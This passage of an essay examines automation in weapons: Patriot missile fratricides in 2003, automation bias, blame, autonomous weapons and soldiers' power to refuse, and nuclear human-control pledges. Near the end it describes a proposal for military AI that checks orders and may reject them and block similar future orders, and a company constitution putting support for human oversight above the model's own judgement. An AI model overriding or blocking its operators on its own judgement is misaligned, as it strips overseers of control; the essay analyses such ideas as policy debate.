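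In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. If a confused crew runs out of time, the system therefore fires only in automatic mode. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, but Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace. Patriot's rules were "brittle", meaning they could not handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision once it had begun. The army's first guidance for Patriot, in the 1980s,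 therefore told crews not to use the mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which batteries used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The army was delighted with the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

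The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for flying home without IFF. The Patriot battery could check encrypted replies, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted replies that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. According to the inquiry, they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

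The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

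US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence by the crew and said they had fired within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was disciplined.

### The F/A-18

Pilots already feared the Patriots, whose radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, listed American Patriots among his main worries in his last email home.

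White was flying back to his aircraft carrier on 2 April when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported his F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile. The command centre accepted the report and marked his path as a missile's. Seconds later another battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were looking at the same hostile missile.

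The second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Suppose the command centre put the chance of a real missile at 70% after the first report, and a second battery would report a real missile 90% of the time. If that battery had only a 1% chance of reporting a missile that was not there, its report would raise the probability to over 99%. But if whatever fooled the first battery had an 80% chance of fooling the second, the probability would rise only to about 72%.

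According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he had either forgotten or never known that the system was still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile where one should have been and locked on to White's aircraft. Hawley doubts that the launch crew was certain it had hit the plane.

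Central Command's summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch. The difference matters for judging the tactical director, who decided to kill if he ordered the launch, but may not have known he was making any decision if he misunderstood the machine. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard procedures for the launch, though the published summary didn't say how. Departing from procedure may therefore have helped cause this death.

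### Automation bias

Investigators blamed both shootings partly on automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine, a mistake Petrov had avoided. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes experiments from the 1990s in which people made more mistakes flying a simulator when they had the help of a very good but imperfect automated system. Some were errors of omission, in which participants missed a problem because the system had not pointed it out. Others were errors of commission, in which they trusted the system even though their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

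Other experiments find the opposite tendency. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. A survey of American soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground found that they tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot aboard to drones, partly because they thought a pilot with "skin in the game" would try harder. Others in the military dispute that result.

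These findings are compatible, because people may overlook the errors of a machine they rely on and may disregard it just after seeing it fail. The American forces did both within a fortnight. Before the war, according to the army's own researchers, Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question". After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled air defence, forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

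"Automation bias" describes that culture better than it describes the minute in which the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Participants in the simulator had learned things that gave them reason to doubt the system, but the Patriot crew had a missile symbol, a matching flight path and no IFF reply, all of which indicated a missile. A perfectly rational crew with the same information might still have fired. The bias did its damage earlier, when the army decided what to teach the crew and how much information to give them.

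### Why a reliable machine is hard to overrule

Patriot's overall record in the war was good. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain and one probable success. None of those missiles did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile, and the Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to these conditions.

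Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it raises about four false alarms. If it also detects all nine real missiles, roughly 30% of its alarms are false, even though it classifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead, the same four false alarms would have made up less than half a percent of all alarms. A crew trained in a war with 900 missiles would trust the alarms far too much in a war with nine, even if the computer were equally accurate in both.

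The type of alarm mattered too. Patriots fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, and nine were real. They fired at only one supposed anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. That is too few cases to prove much, but a battery's success against ballistic missiles gave its crew little reason to trust its alarms about anti-radiation missiles.

Now suppose an operator has a suspicion that is usually sound. She correctly suspects 80% of false alarms and wrongly suspects 5% of genuine ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 alarms if she blocks every launch that she has doubts about:

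| Share of alarms that are false | Friendly aircraft saved | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 50 |
| 30% | 240 | 35 |

Her skill is the same in both rows, but when false alarms are rare, she is wrong about six out of every seven times she overrules the machine. The more reliable the system is, the stronger her own evidence has to be before she should overrule it. She also gets less practice. If one alarm in a hundred is false, an operator who handles ten alarms in her career has a 90% chance of never seeing a false one.

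Overriding can cause more deaths than these counts suggest. If each aircraft carries two people and each missile that gets through kills ten, the operator in the bottom row saves 480 people and lets 350 die. If each missile kills 14 or more, she lets more people die than she saves, even with 30% of alarms false. The coalition feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads, so it was easy to imagine a higher death toll. If an operator had held fire on a real missile, the soldiers under it would have died, though nobody would have blamed automation bias.

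People also misidentify aircraft, even when the machine is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *Machine Failing*, the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, like an attacking fighter. Pilots can misidentify aircraft too. A Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

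Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode, because a crew that had to approve every shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the machine. That requires training on hard cases, but the army had shortened its courses and relied on rote drills. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control.

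### Whether anyone was responsible

Some philosophers think automated weapons could leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose makers and users can no longer predict or control their behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. According to Kevin Schieman's summary in *The Soldier's Share*, Sparrow argues that the laws of war require somebody to be answerable for an unjust killing. If a weapon acts on its own internal states in ways nobody could predict, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold its engineers or the commander responsible, and the machine cannot answer for the killing either. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong however well they performed.

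The Patriot does not fit this argument well, because its failures were predictable. The Defense Science Board called its poor IFF performance "not exactly a surprise", because it had appeared in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. An investigator told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

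Schieman thinks that Sparrow's argument fails even for more advanced weapons. He argues that killing in war is always a shared act, so commanders are responsible for whom or what they send to do it. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green for the murders, but also the superiors who kept him on duty when they had good reason to know that he could not be trusted to kill only enemies. Although a machine cannot share the blame, the superiors who deploy it still bear their part. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler similarly holds that any accountability gap results from institutional choices, and that commanders remain responsible for tasks they delegate to machines.

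These replies are convincing when somebody could have foreseen the danger. A commander can be responsible for a known risk of hitting an aircraft without being able to predict which one the weapon will hit. The replies are weaker when a weapon passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody could have anticipated, because its commander may have done nothing wrong. The state can still owe the victims an explanation and compensation, as an employer may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, but this doesn't mean that anyone deserves blame. Sparrow could fairly say that the responsibility gap he described still exists, though it is smaller than he thought.

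Blame was hard to assign in the Patriot's case because so many people were involved. Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders, among others. Ivor Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the Tornado findings to Parliament, correctly said that no single cause was to blame, but individuals can still be to blame for their part. An official who knew that the IFF was unreliable and left it alone is responsible for that decision, even though the Tornado would not have been shot down without seven other failures.

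### The moral crumple zone

The person at the console can end up with responsibility that belongs to many people. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish uses the title phrase for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. The phrase comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, the human takes the impact and protects "the integrity of the technological system".

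The Patriot shootings only partly fit her idea. An army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the board knew that the track was false and the director did not. But the British inquiry found many causes, and Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

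Naval accidents are better examples of attention falling on a ship's officers rather than on the company that built its equipment. *Machine Failing* notes that the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's combat system. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Vincennes had no such display, so its crew had to work this out by comparing readings during a battle. In 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker after confusion over its touch-screen steering, and ten sailors died. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and kept working with the company that had built the controls.

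There is still a case for holding captains to a strict standard. Filler points out that the Navy relieves a captain whose ship has a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time, because she was responsible for building a crew that could manage without her. Relieving her can also be a precaution and need not imply much moral blame. But this reasoning fits a captain, who oversees training, much better than a junior operator, who receives it. And if accountability stops at the captain, she becomes a crumple zone, absorbing blame for other people's failures. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet that its crew had mistaken for a missile, the Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025 and declined to say who else it had held to account, according to Hope Hodge Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025). The article reports that investigators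 also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, much of which a captain may have had little power to change.

### When an operator has a duty to override

An operator can have a duty to override the machine when it is wrong only if she can tell when it is wrong. For that she needs information from a source that does not share the machine's error. An IFF reply, a flight schedule or a call to someone who knows where friendly aircraft are might provide it, but a second radar affected by the same interference would not.

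She also needs enough time to get that information and think about it. If a call to headquarters takes 90 seconds and the missile will land in 60, a duty to call first prevents her from firing in time. And she needs training, because evidence is of little use to someone who has never seen a false alarm or does not know which commands will make the system shoot. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) argues that supervisors of automated systems usually lack several of these things. They get bored, the machine is too fast for them, and they gradually lose the skills needed to step in.

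Authority matters because an operator who can see that an alarm is false may have no way to stop the launch, or may have orders not to stop it. If she has no way to stop it, she can at most warn someone who does. If only her orders prevent her, the question is whether to disobey them, as in every earlier case, and her duty to obey weakens as the mistake becomes clearer.

An operator who knows that the target is a friendly aircraft must abort the missile even if it ruins her career, because the lives of the two crew matter more. But most alarms leave her in doubt, and then the likely punishment will influence her decision. If the army excuses everyone who fires within the rules but punishes anyone who lets a missile through, firing is always safer for her. An army that does this has little right to complain when crews follow the machine. If it wants them to use their judgement, it has to protect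 them from punishment for reasonable mistakes, whether they fire or hold fire.

The two Patriot cases measure up as follows:

| Condition | Battery that hit the Tornado | Tactical director in the F/A-18 case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Almost none | A second battery, probably making the same error |
| Time | About one minute | Very little, though standby was meant to allow a second look |
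| Training | Trust the system and engage early | Much the same, and he misjudged what his order would do |
| Authority | Free to hold fire | Could leave launchers on standby or abort the missile |
| Protection | Nobody punished for firing | Board recommended a reprimand, but no discipline followed |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no duty to override. They had the authority but little information to base a decision on, and waiting would have meant risking their own lives on the chance that the symbol was wrong. They may have had a smaller duty earlier that night to tell someone that they lacked codes and a proper link to headquarters. According to the inquiry, the missing link may have kept the codes from reaching them, so even reporting the problem would have been difficult.

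The tactical director's position is less clear. He could have kept the launchers on standby, and an officer who controls weapons ought to know what mode they are in. But if Hawley is right, the director never decided to trust the machine over his own judgement, because he thought he still had a decision to make. His error was more like pressing the wrong pedal in a car than obeying a bad order. He deserves some criticism, but less than the people who designed a "second look" that a single routine phrase could cancel.

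The officials who had seen the IFF fail in exercises met the conditions better than anyone on duty on either day. They had years to act, good evidence and the authority to insist on repairs or narrower criteria. Putting launchers on standby required no new technology, but commanders did it only after the Tornado's crew were dead. Hawley had the information and the time but no authority, so he did the only thing he could and warned the army.

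The Air Force's ban on firing without permission moved the decision to people who could see more of the airspace. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and Hawley wrote that the ban in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The Iraqis fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how many people would have died because of the delay.

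## Autonomous weapons and the loss of the power to refuse

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone might circle over a battlefield, recognise a soldier and fire, with nobody approving the shot. Critics often worry that such weapons will make mistakes, as the Patriot batteries did. In *Programmed to Obey*, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that war has always depended on people who can decline to kill, and that a weapon which only follows its program takes away this power to refuse, even if it obeys every law.

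### A permission that soldiers need not use

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and prisoners. It permits attacks on enemy soldiers at almost any time, even when they are asleep or retreating, but never requires anyone to kill them. A sniper may choose not to fire at a lawful target, and his commanders may choose not to order the shot. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom helps keep wars less destructive than the law allows. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds would always use as much force as the law permits.

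Their main example comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars*. George Orwell, fighting the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer calls men caught like this "naked soldiers". An autonomous weapon would have correctly identified him as an enemy combatant and fired.

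The moral idea comes largely from Alex Leveringhaus, who wrote in 2018 that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". Shany and Shereshevsky add that the soldier's reason for holding back need not be compassion and could even be a whim. They also connect the choice with human dignity, quoting Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* on the ideal of people as part authors of their own lives. A soldier who can hold his fire is more than a part in a machine, and his target can still hope. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, neither its user nor its target can believe that the outcome might change.

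However, the appeal to whim has a problem. If all that matters is that the outcome stays open, an engineer could program the weapon to hold fire at random one time in fifty. Its targets would have some hope and a few more would survive, but hardly anyone would think this answered the objection. Orwell's restraint seems valuable because he noticed something about the man and responded to it. So the argument does depend on soldiers' ability to recognise an enemy as a person, though the same soldiers can also hate him.

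Shany and Shereshevsky concede that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice. They also concede that engineers might program weapons for restraint, though they see little sign that states plan to do this. The second concession is larger than it looks, because armies' rules of engagement are often already stricter than the law, and a weapon could follow them. Its programmers would therefore decide whether it uses all the force the law permits. But they can program restraint only for situations they have thought of, and nobody writes a rule for an enemy soldier who is holding up his trousers as he runs.

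### Whether the law already requires human control

Campaigners and many governments want the law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what that means. On the broadest reading, designing the weapon or sending it on a mission is enough. For Shany and Shereshevsky, an operator must be able to intervene in the decision to attack while the weapon is engaging its target. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants an operator who fully understands the situation around the target, has enough time to think about it, and can stop the attack quickly.

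The law of war contains no explicit rule to this effect. Shany and Shereshevsky first consider the Martens clause, a passage over a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent. They see two risks in relying on it. States may ignore a duty that lawyers derive from such a general principle, as they largely did in 2009, when the Red Cross published guidance that armies should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Stretching the principle of humanity could also give others grounds to stretch the principle of military necessity, for instance to justify attacks on a militant group's financial assets.

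Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, wrote in a comment on the right to life that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions, and that states should not use such weapons before establishing that their use is lawful. In battle, the law of war usually prevails over human rights law because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the law of war has no rule on human control that could prevail, so human rights law can fill the gap. Some scholars already reason this way about privacy in wartime.

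A government could answer that the law of war regulates weapons in detail and permits what it does not forbid. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a weapon does not need specific authorisation to be lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons. They would prefer a new treaty, but years of negotiation had not produced one by 2025. As a modest practical step, they propose that a state wanting such a weapon should have to show, when it reviews the weapon's legality, that the weapon would improve compliance with the law by enough to make up for the loss of human choice.

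### Mercy to a soldier who may fight tomorrow

The law of war permits Orwell's choice, but a soldier's own army may forbid it. Renic (2019), in *Battlefield Mercy*, points out that under American military law, a soldier who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage the enemy can face the death penalty. So the freedom Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve is partly a freedom to disobey.

Renic's main example is Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant in the First World War who crept close to the Austrian lines one night. He was about to shoot a young officer when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu wanted one too, and found that he could not shoot, though he wrote, "I knew it was my duty to fire." Renic calls such mercy supererogatory, meaning that it goes beyond duty, which is puzzling if Lussu also broke a duty. To explain how both can be true, Renic borrows an example from the philosopher Frances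 Kamm. A woman on her way to a lunch she has promised to attend comes across a car crash and offers the victim one of her kidneys. She misses the lunch, but nobody would deny that she went beyond her duty.

Renic thinks that sparing an enemy can go beyond duty only if the enemy poses no immediate threat. It is wrong to spare an enemy who is about to attack, and it is a duty to spare one who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to defend himself. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, British helicopter pilots circled over Iraqi tanks to warn the crews, who could escape before the tanks were destroyed.

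Daniel Restrepo goes further. According to Zając's *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, Restrepo holds that it is wrong in most circumstances to kill a soldier who mistakenly believes himself safe and is doing something of no military value, and that the spirit of the law already protects such a soldier. Zając answers that a vulnerable soldier can still be dangerous. A Taliban fighter may be helpless against a drone he can't see while he terrorises the village he is in. A soldier's bath also has military value, since an army needs fit soldiers as much as it needs clean rifles. A soldier who stops to wash has not left the war, just as a driver who stops at a red light has not given up his journey. Zając adds that if Restrepo were right, most ambushes, sniping and long-range fire would be at least morally suspect.

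Zając's objections are convincing against a general immunity for naked soldiers. They are less convincing as a case that Orwell should have fired, because the harm that results from sparing an enemy varies so much. In the invasion that Estlund imagined, each invader killed or severely injured an average of 0.45 people over the whole war. Sparing one on the first day would save his life but lead to nearly half a casualty on average, while sparing one in the last week would lead to almost none. Zając also assumes that the merciful soldier is fighting for a just cause. If he isn't, many philosophers would say that he had no right to kill the enemy at all.

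This dispute matters for autonomous weapons because the argument from choice depends on something like Renic's position. If sparing a naked soldier is wrong, a weapon that never does it is an improvement. If sparing him is a duty, armies can make it a rule, and engineers can try to program weapons to leave bathing men alone. We lose something that no rule could replace only if mercy is good but optional.

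### Frightened soldiers and imagined machines

Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger. In one experiment he cites, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at the wrong target. Anxiety reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. Simulated combat stress impaired the thinking of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have. Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit and kick civilians. Training helps little, since neither warning people about their biases nor telling them to control their emotions reliably works.

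He is just as sceptical about mercy. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the individuals it might spare. By one estimate, 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, which compassion does not prevent. Mercy can also endanger a soldier's own side. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers who saw a German enjoying the spring weather scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

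Heller argues that human control over each attack would bring these weaknesses back, along with automation bias. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification, in which people choose the targets or types of target in advance and certify that the weapon could attack them at least as lawfully as soldiers would. In his view, a human still decides to kill, but does so earlier and can decide while rested, unhurried and far from the fighting.

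In their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that critics think soldiers are good. They care that a soldier, however flawed, understands what killing a person means. They also question whether a decision made in advance is the same as one made at the time of the attack. Heller admits that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack, so the person who certifies it has approved a category of targets rather than a particular death.

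They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Some of his evidence comes from companies selling the technology. One figure, a threat detector's "nearly 95% certainty" in recognising weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping centres and hotels. If one person in fifty in a crowd carried a gun, most of the people a 95% accurate system flagged would be unarmed, for the same reason that a very accurate Patriot can raise many false alarms.

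Even so, a frightened person may do worse. In an experiment that Heller cites, anxious police officers shot about one in five suspects who were trying to surrender. A machine that really was right 95% of the time would have shot one in twenty. Recent general-purpose systems have also outdated Schwarz and Renic's claim that AI is valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings. They are more convincing when they warn that an enemy will try to deceive the weapon, and that tests in friendly conditions are a poor guide to how it would then perform.

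### Whether refusal saves more people than atrocities kill

Soldiers who are able to spare enemies they may lawfully kill are also able to kill unlawfully. Suppose an army has 1,000 chances to kill enemy soldiers lawfully and also encounters 10,000 civilians. If its troops hold fire in 2% of those chances and wrongly kill 0.3% of the civilians, by mistake or on purpose, they spare 20 enemies and kill 30 civilians. Autonomous weapons that take every lawful chance to kill, but wrongly kill only 0.1% of the civilians, spare no enemies and kill 10 civilians. Total deaths are the same, but most people would prefer the weapons because civilians have a stronger claim to protection.

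If the troops held back 10% of the time, the weapons would kill 100 more enemy soldiers to save the same 20 civilians, and the choice would be much harder. Nobody knows how often troops actually hold back. According to a figure Heller cites, about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat, but the rest may have been frightened or had no clear shot, so we can't assume they were merciful.

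These numbers leave out criminal orders, where refusing could save far more people. Heller reports that several philosophers worry a machine cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. He answers that engineers could program weapons never to attack anyone the weapons identify as a civilian, whatever a commander says. He also thinks soldiers carry out illegal orders far more often than they refuse them, and cites the many civilians whom armed forces deliberately kill each year. Those deaths are weak evidence of how often soldiers refuse, since a refused order may leave no victims to count. Milgram's experiments also found that obedience depends heavily on circumstances.

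His proposed safeguard would work well against a rogue lieutenant like Calley, who could not rewrite the weapon's software, but badly against a government that wanted a massacre and could have the software rewritten. Such a government now needs thousands of people to take part, and some of them will refuse, stall, warn the victims or tell a journalist, whereas with autonomous weapons it might need only a few dozen.

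Suppose that autonomous weapons save 500 civilians in a typical war by making fewer mistakes, and that in one war in a hundred, a government orders its forces to kill 200,000 people. If soldiers' reluctance would have saved a quarter of those people, it would also save an average of 500 lives per war. If it would have saved more than a quarter, replacing human soldiers would lead to more deaths than it prevents. At My Lai, the refusals of Dursi and Maples saved nobody at the ditch, which suggests that a few refusals achieve little. But a government that expects many refusals may never give the order.

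The power to refuse is therefore most valuable as protection against people at the top, and it matters less in a state with free courts and a free press, which has other ways to stop a massacre. Such a state may have more to gain from weapons that don't panic, but a dictator can buy the same weapons. Heller himself is most persuaded by a related objection, that a democracy's leaders will find it easier to start a war if few of its own soldiers will die in it.

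### Forty-five seconds to say no

Most military AI in use today only advises. A decision support system analyzes intelligence and recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such systems may be inaccurate and that officers may trust them too much, but they don't think their argument from choice applies to these systems.

They give two reasons. First, an officer who defers to the system is presumably trusting it to know whether a target is lawful. She can accept its answer and still decline to attack for another reason, as Orwell did when he didn't shoot a running man he knew was an enemy. Second, they care whether a person has the formal ability to choose, not how free she is from pressure. Soldiers in battle are under great pressure from comrades and superiors, yet courts still hold them responsible for what they do. Officers also don't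 always defer. In one cited study, national security experts were less willing to begin military action when AI rather than human analysts had assessed the intelligence.

Schwarz and Renic write that officers using systems such as the American military's Project Maven may have to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour. That leaves 45 seconds for each, enough to check that the coordinates match but hardly enough to think about the person being targeted. The officer can still say no, so the formal distinction remains. But she may see only a location and a confidence score, whereas Orwell held back because of something he saw. Like a missile crew with a coded launch order, she has little way of telling when she should refuse.

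If the power to refuse matters for the reasons Orwell's story suggests, an approval given in these conditions preserves little of it. Armies could restore it, but they would need more officers. If an officer needed ten minutes to look at each target and the people around it, 80 targets an hour would take 14 officers instead of one. Armies would also have to show these officers what the machine left out and, as with Patriot crews, protect those who refused. Without such changes, calling the system advisory does little to protect the people it targets.

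### Machines that refuse

Machines could also be allowed to refuse orders. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard proposed "robot rules of engagement" for future military AI. The machine would first check that an order was authentic. It would then keep checking whether the target was military, whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive and whether the attackers had taken all practicable precautions. Finally, it would compare the order with other law and national policy, and look for signs of a motive such as revenge. If an order failed a check, the machine could report the problem and let the commander give a similar order, reject the order but accept similar ones later, or reject it and block similar orders in future. Grimal and Pollard would apply these checks even to a nuclear launch, preferably near the top of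 the chain of command.

In 2026 the American Department of War labelled the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans should stay in the loop partly because they might refuse or report an illegal order. Prompted by the dispute, Patel (2026) asks in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* whether AI should answer to its maker, its user, the government or its own values. He favours political norms, like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, backed by competition among several powers, and rejects complete control by either companies or governments.

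Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. The document generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of the model's other aims, including its own ethical judgement, during the current period of AI development. Its stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. The model may still decline a task. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage saying that the model should then act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means saying openly that it is not helping instead of secretly doing the work badly.

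## Pledges to keep a human in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons or over the decision to use them. Taken at face value, their pledges rule out a computer that launches missiles by itself. They help an officer who should doubt a warning much less, because AI may already have filtered and interpreted what she sees, and no state has promised anyone a right to refuse. A few strategists would let a machine control retaliation, because a threat may deter better if nobody can stop it from being carried out.

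### What the nuclear powers have promised

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Britain had promised to keep "human political control" of its weapons at all times, whatever part AI played in its strategic systems. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, saying it applied "in all cases" to informing and executing the president's decisions.

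Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese white paper a year later said that people must "take the ultimate responsibility". Russia told the treaty's 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan also supports the principle. The Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

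In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared as policy that AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it set no penalty. A 2023 bill to deny federal money to any autonomous system for launching nuclear weapons did not become law. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for a resolution on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

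These texts protect different human roles. A system in which the president pressed a button and computers did everything else would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, but it would leave no missile crew who could refuse the order. The defence act's wording protects the crew's role, since turning a key is a positive human action, but it does not cover the warnings that lead to an order. The allied promise of 2022 covers both the crew's role and the warnings, because it includes actions critical to "informing" a decision.

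There is no agreement on what these pledges require. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target, and it is unclear how it would apply to a warning. An officer who clicks "accept" on an assessment written by software might count as being in the loop. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, found little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human control". In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on applying or enforcing the principle.

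All the pledges assume that the people in the loop will faithfully carry out their leaders' decisions. They leave room for justified disobedience only by keeping someone there who could disobey. That is still valuable, because a fully automatic launch would remove the possibility. But the person also needs a reason to doubt, which depends on what happens before the order.

### One warning, from sensor to president

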